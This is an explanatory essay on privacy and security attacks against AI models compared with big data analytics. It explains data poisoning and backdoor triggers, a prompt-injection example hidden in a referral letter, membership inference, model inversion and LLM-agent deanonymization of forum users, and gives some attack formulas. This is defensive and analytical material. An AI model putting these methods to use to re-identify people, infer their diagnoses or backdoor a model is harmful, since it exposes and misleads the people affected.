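# Security and data-misuse risks of AI systems compared with big data analytics, and how far existing frameworks cover them

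## What changes when data is used to train a model

Big data analytics collects, links and queries very large datasets to produce statistics, profiles or scores. The records stay in storage, where staff can search and correct them. An AI system is software built around a model that learned its behaviour from data. These systems include simple predictive models, such as a score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital, as well as chatbots and agents (programs that carry out tasks, such as sending email, on a user's behalf). Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and the model still works if the original records are locked away or deleted.

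Big data analytics and AI systems both expose the people in the data. Thieves copy databases, outsiders re-identify people in anonymised records, and organisations use data for purposes nobody agreed to. These risks remain when data is used to train a model, because somebody still has to collect and store it. Training also adds new risks, since an outsider may be able to recover training data from the model, corrupt the model through the examples it learns from, or manipulate its behaviour through the text it processes. Many of the security rules now in force date from the age of databases, so it matters which of these risks are new.

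Security engineers classify harms as breaches of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, so a thief who copies patient files breaches it. Integrity means that nobody can alter the data or the system without permission, so an intruder who changes a blood group in a patient's file breaches it. Availability means that the system works when its users need it, so ransomware that locks the files breaches it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI, uses the same three categories but calls confidentiality "privacy". For generative models it adds misuse, in which an attacker gets around limits that the developer placed on the model.

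### One hospital dataset, two paths

Suppose a hospital group pools ten years of patient records containing diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and dates. Staff use an analytics platform to query the records, for example to count how many diabetic patients came back within a month. The group then trains a model on the same records to predict the next entries in a patient's history, and lets outside clinics use the model.

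Analytics and model training face much the same risks when data is collected, but they differ in how far the effects of a false record spread. In both cases, an attacker can read the feed from a bedside monitor, send false readings from a tampered device, or block the intake for everyone with a flood of traffic. The US standards agency, NIST (2019), notes in volume 4 of its *Big Data Interoperability Framework* that when analysts look for trends in massive datasets, a few bad entries can get lost in the overall counts and leave the trend accurate. The size of the dataset gives a model less protection. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of poisoning, the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger pattern that the attacker chose. Good data elsewhere in the set may not dilute the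 backdoor, because the trigger occurs almost nowhere else. Poisoning was known well before the present wave of AI. Vassilev and colleagues date the first attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

Storage raises familiar problems too. An intruder can copy the database, edit it or encrypt it for ransom, and pooling many records in one place makes the effort more worthwhile. Training a model gives thieves another target, the file of weights, and usually a second copy of the data in a development environment. Someone who steals the weights can query the model without the owner logging or limiting the attempts.

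Training has no real counterpart in the analytics platform beyond building tables and indexes. An intruder during training can read the training copy, alter records, labels, code or the weights themselves, or block the work by shutting down the computers that do it. Poisoning can also deny people the use of the finished model by making it too inaccurate. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, says that a model gets its decision rules from its training data, so anyone who can tamper with that data can change how the system decides. In the analytics platform, the rules are in a query that people can read, and staff who find a false record can correct it and run the query again. A model's rules cannot be corrected line by line, so the team may have to find the bad examples and retrain it.

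The guidance recommends cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and a ledger of every change to the data. These are sound measures against tampering after the hospital has taken in the data, but a hash does not help if the record was already false when it arrived.

The largest difference appears when the data is used. The analytics platform gives accounts to known staff, and permissions can apply to particular rows or columns, so a billing clerk can see invoices but not psychiatric notes. An attacker who steals a login can read whatever data that login can access. If the hospital shares records without names, the attacker can also try re-identification, which means linking the records back to the people they describe.

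A model has no rows on which to set permissions. Every answer comes from the same weights, which all the patients helped to shape, and a person who can send queries may be able to work backwards from the answers:

- Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the hospital trained the model only on people with HIV, a "yes" amounts to a diagnosis.
- Model inversion means using a model's outputs or weights to infer hidden attributes of a person or to rebuild typical training inputs.
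- Training-data extraction means getting a model to output passages of its training data word for word.

None of these requires a break-in. Cryptography that keeps the data secret during training does not stop them, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, because the data leaks through the finished model. Differential privacy can limit this leakage, with some loss of accuracy, by setting a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change a computation's output.

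*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested how much EHRMamba2, a model much like the hospital model imagined here, leaks in practice. EHRMamba2 was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, so the team could compare its output with those records. They gave the model part of a patient's history, left out any code directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and had the model generate many possible continuations. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

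Given only basic details such as age and sex, the model did little better than chance and flagged nobody. When it was also given the first 50 codes of the record, it flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions. About 72% of those flags were correct, but they covered only around one in nine of the patients who had such a diagnosis. An attacker who already has 50 entries from someone's medical file also knows a good deal about that person without the model.

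A correct prediction isn't necessarily a leak, either. The model suggested HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and a doctor might well suspect the same. Alcohol abuse also appeared in 31% of the model's continuations for a 48-year-old whose prompt showed a history of falls, a transfer to the emergency department and a quick discharge. The team marked that case for further testing because they saw no relevant cue in the prompt. But falls are arguably a weak hint of drinking, which illustrates how hard it is to separate memory of a patient from general medical knowledge.

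An attacker in the use stage may also want to alter a system's output or block access to it. On the analytics platform, this requires write access or enough traffic to overload the server. A model is vulnerable to queries designed to consume as much computation as possible. If it reads text, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model follows text in its input as an instruction although its operator did not intend it to. For example, a line hidden in a referral letter might lead a chatbot to leave an allergy out of its summary.

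NIST warned that big data projects treat data as "permanent by default", so records may outlast the security measures around them. When a patient wants to leave the analytics platform, staff can at least find and erase the patient's row, but they then have to track down the copies in backups and exports. An attacker may read an old drive that nobody wiped, forge a request to delete a record that somebody needs, or lock the system so that the hospital cannot carry out a required deletion.

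Erasing the patient's row does not change the model's weights. The hospital can retrain the model without the patient's data or try machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of chosen training examples. The quicker techniques avoid full retraining but give only approximate results. The NSA guidance on secure deletion covers wiping storage drives, which is good advice for either system but does not remove what a model has already learned. Whatever the hospital does, a clinic that downloaded an earlier version of the weights still has that copy.

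### Threats on the big data lists

Specialists had studied many of these risks before chatbots were common. *CSA Releases the Expanded Top Ten Big Data Security & Privacy Challenges* (2013) describes how a Cloud Security Alliance working group compiled its list. The group interviewed members and surveyed trade journals to find pressing problems, studied the published solutions, and kept the problems that those solutions did not cover. The list therefore shows the gaps as of 2013 and would omit a serious threat that already had a good remedy.

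Some of the ten challenges concern infrastructure: securing non-relational databases and computations that run across many machines, and protecting stored data and transaction logs. Others concern control over who sees what, through encryption attached to the data itself, fine-grained access control and audits, and real-time monitoring. Two more are mining data at scale while preserving privacy, and validating and filtering input from end points such as sensors and phones. The last is data provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since.

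NIST's working group, with members from industry, universities and government, used that list as a starting point. NIST (2015) published the first version of the security volume, and the 2019 text is the third. The agency notes that the series records outside perspectives and does not represent its official positions. The group sorted its topics into data confidentiality, provenance, system health, and a broad remainder of policy and social questions. The first three roughly match confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST places input validation under provenance and says the system should check that data comes from an authenticated source, has the right form and makes sense under the application's rules. A source that keeps sending bad data may lose some of its ability to submit.

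So two of the main defences now proposed against poisoning were already on the lists. The *AI Exchange*, an open guide to AI threats from the software security nonprofit OWASP, includes data poisoning among the threats that also matter for big data systems with no model. However, a patient who enters plausible but false symptoms through a genuine account will probably pass all the older checks. So will the referral letter with a hidden instruction, because free text has no fixed format to violate.

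Another gap is privacy attacks by people who are authorised to query a system. The NIST group recognised that searches could re-identify people and suggested limiting some queries, but its taxonomy concentrates on unauthorised access to personal information. The group described the privacy risks that arise from processing such information as important, but said it lacked the time to explore them in depth. Membership inference and model inversion fall largely among these processing risks, because the attacker can be an ordinary customer using the model as its owner allows.

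### Frameworks, catalogues, standards and laws

The documents that call for safeguards differ in how specific they are and in what happens to an organisation that ignores them.

A voluntary framework sets goals and a way of working towards them, but leaves most of the means to the organisation. No regulator fines an organisation merely for disregarding it. Vassilev and colleagues say that their guidance is not legally binding.

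A control catalogue lists specific safeguards, called controls, such as input validation and least privilege (giving each user and program only the access it needs). The NSA guidance refers readers to one such catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53. Organisations choose controls according to their risks, but they must adopt any that a law or contract requires.

A technical standard is a specification that a standards body has agreed on. Some standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security management, set requirements that an outside auditor can check. Standards and control catalogues overlap, because an annex to ISO/IEC 27001 is a catalogue of controls.

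A binding law imposes duties that a regulator or court can enforce. For example, the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits using personal data collected for one purpose for another that is incompatible with it. The hospital itself could break this rule, without any attacker, if it collected records for treatment and then trained a commercial product on them. On security, laws usually require "appropriate" measures and leave the detail to standards and catalogues. A statement that the rules "cover" poisoning may therefore mean that a regulator can punish a company for neglecting it, or only that a voluntary document mentions it.

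### Three questions for each case

Asking the same questions about every attack or misuse helps distinguish new risks from old ones. What did someone gain, or what harm did someone suffer? Would an analytics database have allowed the same thing? Which existing safeguard would have helped?

In the case of the 48-year-old with the falls, the information gained was a guess at alcohol abuse. The guess would expose private data if it came from that person's record, but would otherwise be a fairly ordinary inference. An analytics database would have shown the recorded diagnosis to anyone with access to the row, but someone without a login would have seen nothing. A published table of diagnoses by age and reason for admission might have supported a similar guess.

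Tighter access controls on the stored records would have done little, because the hospital in the example deliberately opened its model to outsiders. Pre-release tests of the kind Tonekaboni and colleagues propose would have found the problem. OWASP divides controls into conventional ones that apply to AI as they stand, conventional ones that need adapting, and new ones. It puts query rate limits in the second group, and these would at least slow down an attacker who has to generate many continuations for every patient.

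## Re-identifying people in released data: the Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars for improvements to its film recommendations. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers had given over six years. It removed the subscribers' names, but each record listed the films that one subscriber had rated, with the scores and dates. Netflix said subscribers probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of the data.

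The leak came from the ratings themselves, not from the models contestants would train on them, so the case shows how much an ordinary dataset can reveal. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied how much an attacker must know about a subscriber to find the right record. Eight ratings with their dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough.

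### How the matching worked

The algorithm scores every record by how well it fits what the attacker knows. Ratings and dates close to the known ones raise the score, and obscure films count for more than blockbusters. The algorithm returns a match only if the best score exceeds the second-best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. The rule is necessary because Netflix published the records of only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the person the attacker is looking for might not be in the data. When the researchers deleted a target's record and ran the search again, the algorithm usually returned no match.

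A few ratings are enough to identify a subscriber because each one rules out many other records. If a wrong record has at most an even chance of matching any one fact the attacker knows, each fact removes at least half of the remaining wrong records on average. Nineteen facts would then cut 480,189 records to an average of less than one wrong record, since 2 to the power of 19 is 524,288. A database twice as large would need only one more fact. Film ratings identify people with fewer facts than this, because each person has rated a tiny fraction of the catalogue and about 90% of the subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular.

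Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack on a few dozen users of IMDb, a website where people rate films publicly. They found two matches. The best-matching Netflix record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next in one case and 15 in the other, while for nearly all the other users the gap was no more than 2. One of the matched Netflix records contained ratings of political documentaries, religious films and films with gay themes, and the researchers could use these to guess at views the person had not revealed on IMDb. Nobody confirmed the two identities, and the sample was too small to show how many IMDb users were at risk. The 99% figure also applies only if the attacker already has the eight ratings, though an attacker might learn several of them from a chat about films at work.

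Access controls could not have helped, because Netflix published the data on purpose. The best-known remedy at the time was k-anonymity, which means blurring or removing details until at least k people share each combination of identifying attributes. It requires the publisher to know in advance which attributes could identify someone, and a rating of any film might. Hiding anyone would have taken heavy noise, which Narayanan and Shmatikov argue would have ruined the data for recommendations. Netflix seems to have added very little. The researchers located the records of two acquaintances in the dataset and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had been changed in one and 5 of 229 in the other.

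Netflix could instead have kept the records on its own servers, run the contestants' programs there and published only the results. That would have stopped this attack, but summary results can also reveal information about individuals.

### Getting records back from statistics

Suppose a hospital reports that 12 patients on a ward have HIV, and elsewhere that 11 do, excluding the patient in bed 4. Subtracting one figure from the other reveals that this patient has HIV. In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that much less obvious sets of statistics have the same weakness. They considered a database with one secret yes-or-no entry for each of n people, and an attacker who may ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". Even if the answers contain random errors, an attacker who asks about enough random groups can work out nearly everyone's entry with a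 feasible amount of computing, provided every error is much smaller than the square root of n. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so errors of two or three people per answer offer little protection.

The US Census Bureau later tried this kind of attack on its own tables. For the 2010 census it had published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks, which can have only one resident. The bureau did not allow the release of individual records in such geographic detail, but it allowed tables because it assumed that combining people's data into totals would hide individuals. It had also swapped some households' locations in the data.

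In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. This takes no special skill for one block in Yankton, South Dakota, which has a single resident. One table gives the person's race, another the sex and age group, and a third whether the person is Hispanic, which together describe a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. For larger blocks, the team treated the tables as equations and used software to find a set of records that satisfied them all. For a block in Alabama with 16 residents, only one set of records fits the tables.

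Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, criticized the project's earlier results, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so an attacker could not know which was right. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating the largest share of records that could differ between any two reconstructions. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, that share was zero. The objection therefore fails for those blocks, and an attacker can do the same calculation from public data. Some doubt remains for the other blocks, but nationwide no more than 20.1% of the reconstructed records could be wrong.

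The reconstruction is less dramatic than it sounds, because the tables already gave the exact number of males and females in each age group on every block, and the software only had to add race and ethnicity. The reconstructed records also have no names, so an attacker needs a list of names, addresses, ages and sexes from another source. Even so, the team found that such an attacker could learn sensitive information about people in the fully reconstructed blocks. Guessing the most common group on each block would be wrong for the 3.4 million people who differed from it, but the attacker could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy.

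Averages can also reveal who took part in a study. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, detected people who supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. They compared the mixture with a person's own profile at a very large number of positions where human DNA varies. If the person contributed, the mixture is very slightly closer to their profile than it would otherwise be. The difference at one position is almost meaningless, but the combined difference over enough positions is unmistakable.

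The team had forensic samples in mind, but a table of genetic averages for the patients in a disease study is also a mixture. Someone who holds a person's DNA profile could use the table to test whether that person was among the patients, and so learn that they had the disease. Later membership inference attacks on trained models similarly test whether a person's data was in the training set.

### Differential privacy

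Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a guarantee that holds whatever else an attacker knows. Let M be a computation that involves some randomness, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The limit also holds when D and D′ are swapped. If ε (epsilon) is close to zero, the output is almost equally likely whichever record the person supplies, so an attacker learns almost nothing about that person from it.

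For example, suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. Each person tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People therefore give the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Someone who has taken drugs says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 3 for "yes" and also for "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

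Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee has taken drugs, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the employer sees that the employee answered "yes", the odds rise to 3 to 9, a chance of 25%. The employee can still plausibly say that the "yes" came from the coin.

The researcher can still estimate how common drug use is. If a share p of people have taken drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 350 out of 1,000 people say "yes", the estimate is 20%. Its standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is less precise than the 1.3 points if everyone had told the truth.

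Protection also weakens with repetition. If the same person answers five times with fresh coin tosses, the ratio can reach 3 to the power of 5, or 243. In general the epsilons add up, so an organisation has to limit their total. This fits Dinur and Nissim's finding that too many accurate answers expose everyone. An agency with a trusted database can instead collect true answers and add noise to the counts it publishes. In the hospital example, the two counts would then differ by a random amount, so subtracting them would reveal little about bed 4.

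Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium even if that smoker never took part in it.

The Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues found that it defeated the reconstruction attack and kept the data accurate enough for drawing voting districts, while the alternatives failed to do one or the other. Many of these researchers worked for the bureau, so they were partly judging their own system.

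In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise from all its statistics. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* reproduces the order, which makes coarsening the preferred protection, for example by using broader categories or larger areas. According to The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), the bureau's leaders take the ban to cover swapping as well, so they can reuse neither the 2010 method nor the 2020 one. The department says it wants to maintain public confidence in the data. In NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), Abowd says coarsening will drastically reduce the detail in the 2030 figures. Quinterno's *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (2026) reports that by September the bureau had indefinitely delayed one release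 from its yearly American Community Survey.

### What language models changed

The Netflix attack needed data that was already in a table. Most of what people write under a pseudonym is ordinary text, and to identify the writer, someone had to read it and follow up the clues. That could take hours for each person, which protected almost everyone.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models remove this protection. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and used a model to strip out names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave an agent with web search a summary of what each person had posted. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%) and gave a wrong name for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1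 and $4.

The team also tried the agent on real interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The team judged that the agent correctly identified nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and got two wrong. Nobody could check these matches against a known answer.

To compare language models with older methods, the researchers built a more controlled attack. One model summarised each person's posts. The system converted the summaries into lists of numbers representing their meaning and used these to find the most similar candidates. Another model then reasoned about which candidate fit best, and the system named someone only if its confidence score was high enough. The older method, adapted from the Netflix algorithm, again gave extra weight to rare attributes. The table shows the share of people each method found when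 99% of its answers had to be right.

| Task | Candidates | Netflix-style matching | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match users across film forums on Reddit | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's older and newer comments | 10,000 | near 0% | about a third |

The Netflix attack had far less information to work with in the film test than an attacker with eight dated ratings from the Netflix data would have, so its near-zero results do not mean that it was weak on that data. In the film test, the two halves of a user's history had only 2.5 titles in common on average, and a model had to guess the ratings from the tone of the comments. The language models also did much better when users mentioned more of the same films in both places. At 90% precision, they found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one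 film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Calculating a Netflix-style score takes little computation once the data is in a table, so the savings come from automating the reading and searching that people used to do. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. But at a few dollars per person, an attacker no longer needs a special reason to pick a particular person.

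Recall would probably be lower for people who take care to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had published their real identities, so they had little reason to watch what they said elsewhere. Two halves of one Reddit account are also likely to resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Some of the posts may also have been in the models' training data, though memorization alone would not explain why results improved when the models reasoned for longer.

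Defences are limited. Websites can limit bulk downloads and block automated scraping. AI companies can watch for misuse, but it is hard to spot because summarising a profile or ranking a list looks like ordinary work. Differential privacy does little to protect people whose posts are public, because readers want to see the posts themselves.

### Familiar problems on a larger scale

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) that AI mostly remixes existing privacy problems and often makes them much worse. He calls it "the future that has long been predicted" and blames privacy laws that were already inadequate.

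In *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023) seem at first to disagree. They compared 321 incidents involving AI and privacy with Solove's 2006 list of privacy problems. They counted a risk as created by AI if AI made it possible, and as worsened if AI only increased its scale, reach, frequency or intensity. By their count, AI had created or worsened the risk in 298 incidents (92.8%).

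That total includes the worsening that Solove describes, and even some of the "created" risks are close to it. Lee and colleagues classify facial recognition in shops and classrooms as a created risk, although guards and teachers have always recognised faces. The only kind of risk they found missing from Solove's list was the use of AI to infer traits such as character or sexual orientation from a person's face or voice. By their definitions, the attack on Hacker News users would probably count as worsening an old risk, since a patient investigator could have done the same.

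The incidents behind the 92.8% came from a database of AI controversies that journalists had reported, so the figure does not estimate how often AI products harm privacy. The team collected the incidents in August 2023, before AI agents were common. Surveillance and facial recognition make up a large part of the sample.

AI made the least difference to data security. Lee and colleagues judged that AI had not meaningfully changed the risk in 12 of the 17 incidents where an organisation had failed to protect the data it held. For example, the hackers who broke into the security-camera company Verkada exploited ordinary security mistakes. One of the other five incidents involved Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot trained on real conversations, which revealed the names, nicknames and home addresses of people who had taken part in them.

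## Inferring patients' genes from a drug-dosing model

The Netflix attack worked on records the company had released. Medical researchers more often keep their records private and publish only the model they built from them, sometimes as a formula in a journal article. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether an outsider could use such a formula to work out a patient's genes. They called the technique model inversion because the model predicts a dose from a patient's genes and other details, while the attacker infers the genes from the dose.

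The drug was warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Too small a dose leaves the patient at risk of a stroke, too large a dose can cause uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold from one patient to the next. Two genes account for part of the difference. VKORC1 affects how the body recycles vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, and CYP2C9 affects how the body breaks down the drug. Standard practice at the time was to start every patient on the same dose and adjust it over weeks of blood tests. A model that takes genes into account can give a better first estimate of the right dose.

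Fredrikson and colleagues used records that the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium had gathered at 21 sites in nine countries. The records were public and did not include names, so the team could use them in place of private hospital data and check every guess. They built the dosing model from 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for testing. The model was a linear regression, which starts from a base dose and adds or subtracts an amount for each fact about the patient, such as age, weight or gene version.

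### How the attack worked

The attacker knows the dose a patient eventually settled on and the patient's age, race, height and weight, as a pharmacist or an insurer might. The attacker can also run the model, and knows how common each attribute is among patients and how large the model's errors usually are. Medical studies often publish these figures.

The attacker lists every possible patient who fits the known facts, with every combination of the unknown ones, and runs each through the model. A candidate gets more weight if the predicted dose is close to the real dose and if the candidate's attributes are common. The attacker then adds up the weights for each version of the gene and picks the version with the highest total. For a gene version g, the total is

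score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) × p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_d).

The sum runs over all candidates x who have version g. f(x) is the dose the model predicts, y is the real dose, π(y, f(x)) is the probability of the real dose given that prediction, and each p is the share of patients with one of the candidate's attributes. Multiplying the shares treats the attributes as independent, which is often false (tall people tend to weigh more) but is the most neutral assumption for an attacker who has only the separate shares.

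A simpler case shows how a patient's dose can reveal information about their genes. Among 100 patients, 30 carry a variant that makes people sensitive to the drug. Doctors settle on a low dose for 70% of the carriers (21 people) and 20% of the other patients (14 people). Of the 35 patients on a low dose, 21 are carriers, so learning that a patient is on a low dose raises the probability that they carry the variant from 30% to 60%. Learning that a patient is on a higher dose lowers it to about 14%, because 9 of those 65 patients are carriers.

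In the study, always guessing the most common version of VKORC1 was right for 36% of patients, while the attack was right for up to 58%. A model the team trained specifically to predict the gene did only about five percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither method improved on always guessing the most common version, which was right 75% of the time.

VKORC1 was the easier target partly because it has a large effect on the dose. *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*, a review of the genetics, reports that it explains about 27% of the variation in dose between patients. About half of the variation remains unexplained even after adding CYP2C9 and the non-genetic factors. That limits how well anyone can predict the dose from the genes, and how well an attacker can infer the genes from the dose.

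### Statistics or a leak?

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to this kind of result in a 2016 blog post titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". The calculation with the 100 patients also works for someone who never took part in the study, even someone who first took warfarin years after it ended. On this view, the attacker has learned a fact about warfarin and applied it to a patient, and nobody's record has leaked.

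Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) cite the post and agree with it in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They argue that the developer of a useful model cannot prevent such inferences, because a model that predicts well for new patients must have learned a pattern that also applies to them.

One reply is that the attack was about three percentage points more accurate at inferring VKORC1 for patients in the training data than for other patients. A gap persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues divided the patients in 100 other ways, so the model did reveal something about the particular people it was trained on. But the gap is small compared with the attack's 22-point improvement over guessing. Shokri and colleagues add that an attacker could measure the gap only by already knowing who was in the training data.

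Another reply is that an employer who infers a patient's genetic condition from a prescription can do the same harm whether or not the formula was derived from that patient's own record. This seems right, but it is an argument for protecting patients against such inferences rather than for protecting the study's records. Deleting a patient's record from the study would hardly help that patient, because the remaining records would produce almost the same formula.

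If McSherry is right, the remaining harm is the extra risk a patient takes by joining the study, which here is a few points of accuracy. If any unwanted inference counts as a breach, everyone who takes warfarin is exposed, and protecting them requires keeping doses confidential or limiting what employers and insurers may do with genetic guesses. VKORC1 mostly matters for how people respond to drugs like warfarin, so a correct guess would hurt few people, but the same attack on a gene linked to dementia would be more serious.

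An attacker could have made much the same inference from an analytics database without a model, because a published table of average doses by gene version contains most of the information needed.

### What privacy noise did to patients

Fredrikson and colleagues also built versions of the dosing model with differential privacy, using several values of ε (a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy). At an ε of 1 or less, the attack on VKORC1 worked no better for training patients than for others, and only about five points better than guessing. At an ε of 20, the noise made little difference to the attack.

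The team then simulated a clinical trial. They drew patients from the 853 they had held back and set each patient's first dose in three ways: the standard 10 milligrams a day, the ordinary genetic model, and a model with noise added to protect privacy. They adjusted later doses by doctors' usual rules and estimated each patient's risk over 90 days with a mathematical model of the body's response to warfarin.

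With ε at 5 or below, the noisy models raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard dose. The standard dose uses no genetic data, so it would have been safer for patients than these models and revealed nothing about their genes. The noisy models began to help patients only at an ε of about 20, where they gave little privacy.

The patients were simulated, and the team tested only two ways of adding noise. A larger study would need less noise for the same ε, so better doses should be possible. But a more accurate formula would also better capture the link between VKORC1 and the dose. Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups, so the attack would work again on everyone who takes the drug.

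### Reconstructing a face

In 2015, three of the warfarin researchers applied model inversion to face recognition. The model they attacked gave a confidence score for each person it was trained to recognise. An attacker who knew only a name could start with a blank image, change the pixels slightly to raise the score for that name, and repeat until the image resembled the person.

Shokri and colleagues explain that the attack produces roughly an average of everything the model has learned to put under one label. In a face recognition model, all the pictures under a label show the same person, so the average looks like that person. When they tried the method on a model that sorts photographs into categories such as dogs and trucks, they got blurs that no one could recognise. The attack does not recover a training photograph in either case.

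McSherry's objection is weaker here than in the warfarin study. The model has labels only for people whose photographs were in its training data, so the attack cannot reconstruct anyone else's face. The harm is slight for most people with photographs online, but revealing the face of someone named in a private system, such as a list of police informants, could do serious harm.

### Testing who was in the training data

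Membership inference avoids the dispute about statistics because it tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. Homer and colleagues had done this with averaged DNA data, and Shokri and colleagues showed that it also works on trained models. Models often make more confident predictions about examples they were trained on than about new ones, but an attacker needs to know how to recognize the difference. So Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target model. They knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, so they could use those models' outputs to train another model to distinguish training records from new ones.

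They tested this on models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services built from 10,000 shopping records. Half of the records they tested were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The median accuracy was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's. It was over 70% against a model trained on hospital stays in Texas.

Those shopping models were badly overfitted, meaning they had learned their training examples much better than the general pattern. Google's correctly classified 99.9% of its training records but only 66% of new ones. On a different dataset, where a model was equally accurate on training records and new ones, the attack did no better than random guessing. That model also had only two possible outputs, which gave the attacker less information.

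Average accuracy is a poor measure of an attack's danger. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks that are each right 50.05% of the time on average. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else, so it does serious harm to a few people. The second is right 50.05% of the time for each person, which makes it useless.

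The simplest real attack had the same problem as the second one. It labels a record a member of the training data whenever the model's error on that record is low enough. Against a model that classifies small photographs, it was right about 60% of the time, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of pictures it rated most likely to be members. Most of its success came from identifying pictures that were not in the training data.

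Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a very low false-positive rate, which is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags, and then measuring the true-positive rate, which is the share of members it catches. The advantage is easiest to see when members are rare. Imagine an attacker checking 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in a hospital's training data:

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
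|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
| 8.4% | 0.1% | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| 2.2% | 0.001% | 22 | 1 | 96% |

An attack with the rates in the first row is 60% accurate on a balanced test, but its flagging a record is almost no evidence that the record was in the training data. The other two rows use the rates Carlini and colleagues achieved on the photograph model with their likelihood-ratio attack.

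Their method allows for the fact that some records are easier than others. A model may be 95% confident about a typical picture of a truck that it has never seen, so high confidence there is no evidence of membership. If models are usually 10% confident about a strange picture and this one is 95% confident, it has probably trained on that picture. To measure the difference, the attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without, and notes how confident each one is in the correct answer. After rescaling, the two sets of scores roughly follow two bell curves. The attacker then queries the target and calculates

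Λ = p(score | record in training data) / p(score | record not in training data).

A large Λ suggests membership. If the two probabilities are known exactly, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no test can identify more members at a given false-positive rate than one based on Λ. In practice, the attacker only estimates these probabilities.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of members and the simple method identified none. An older attack identified 2.2%, although its average accuracy was 53.5%, lower than the simple method's. Ranking the attacks by average accuracy would therefore have understated the risk from the older one. People with unusual records, such as a patient with a rare disease, are likely to be most at risk because a single unusual record can noticeably change a model's answers.

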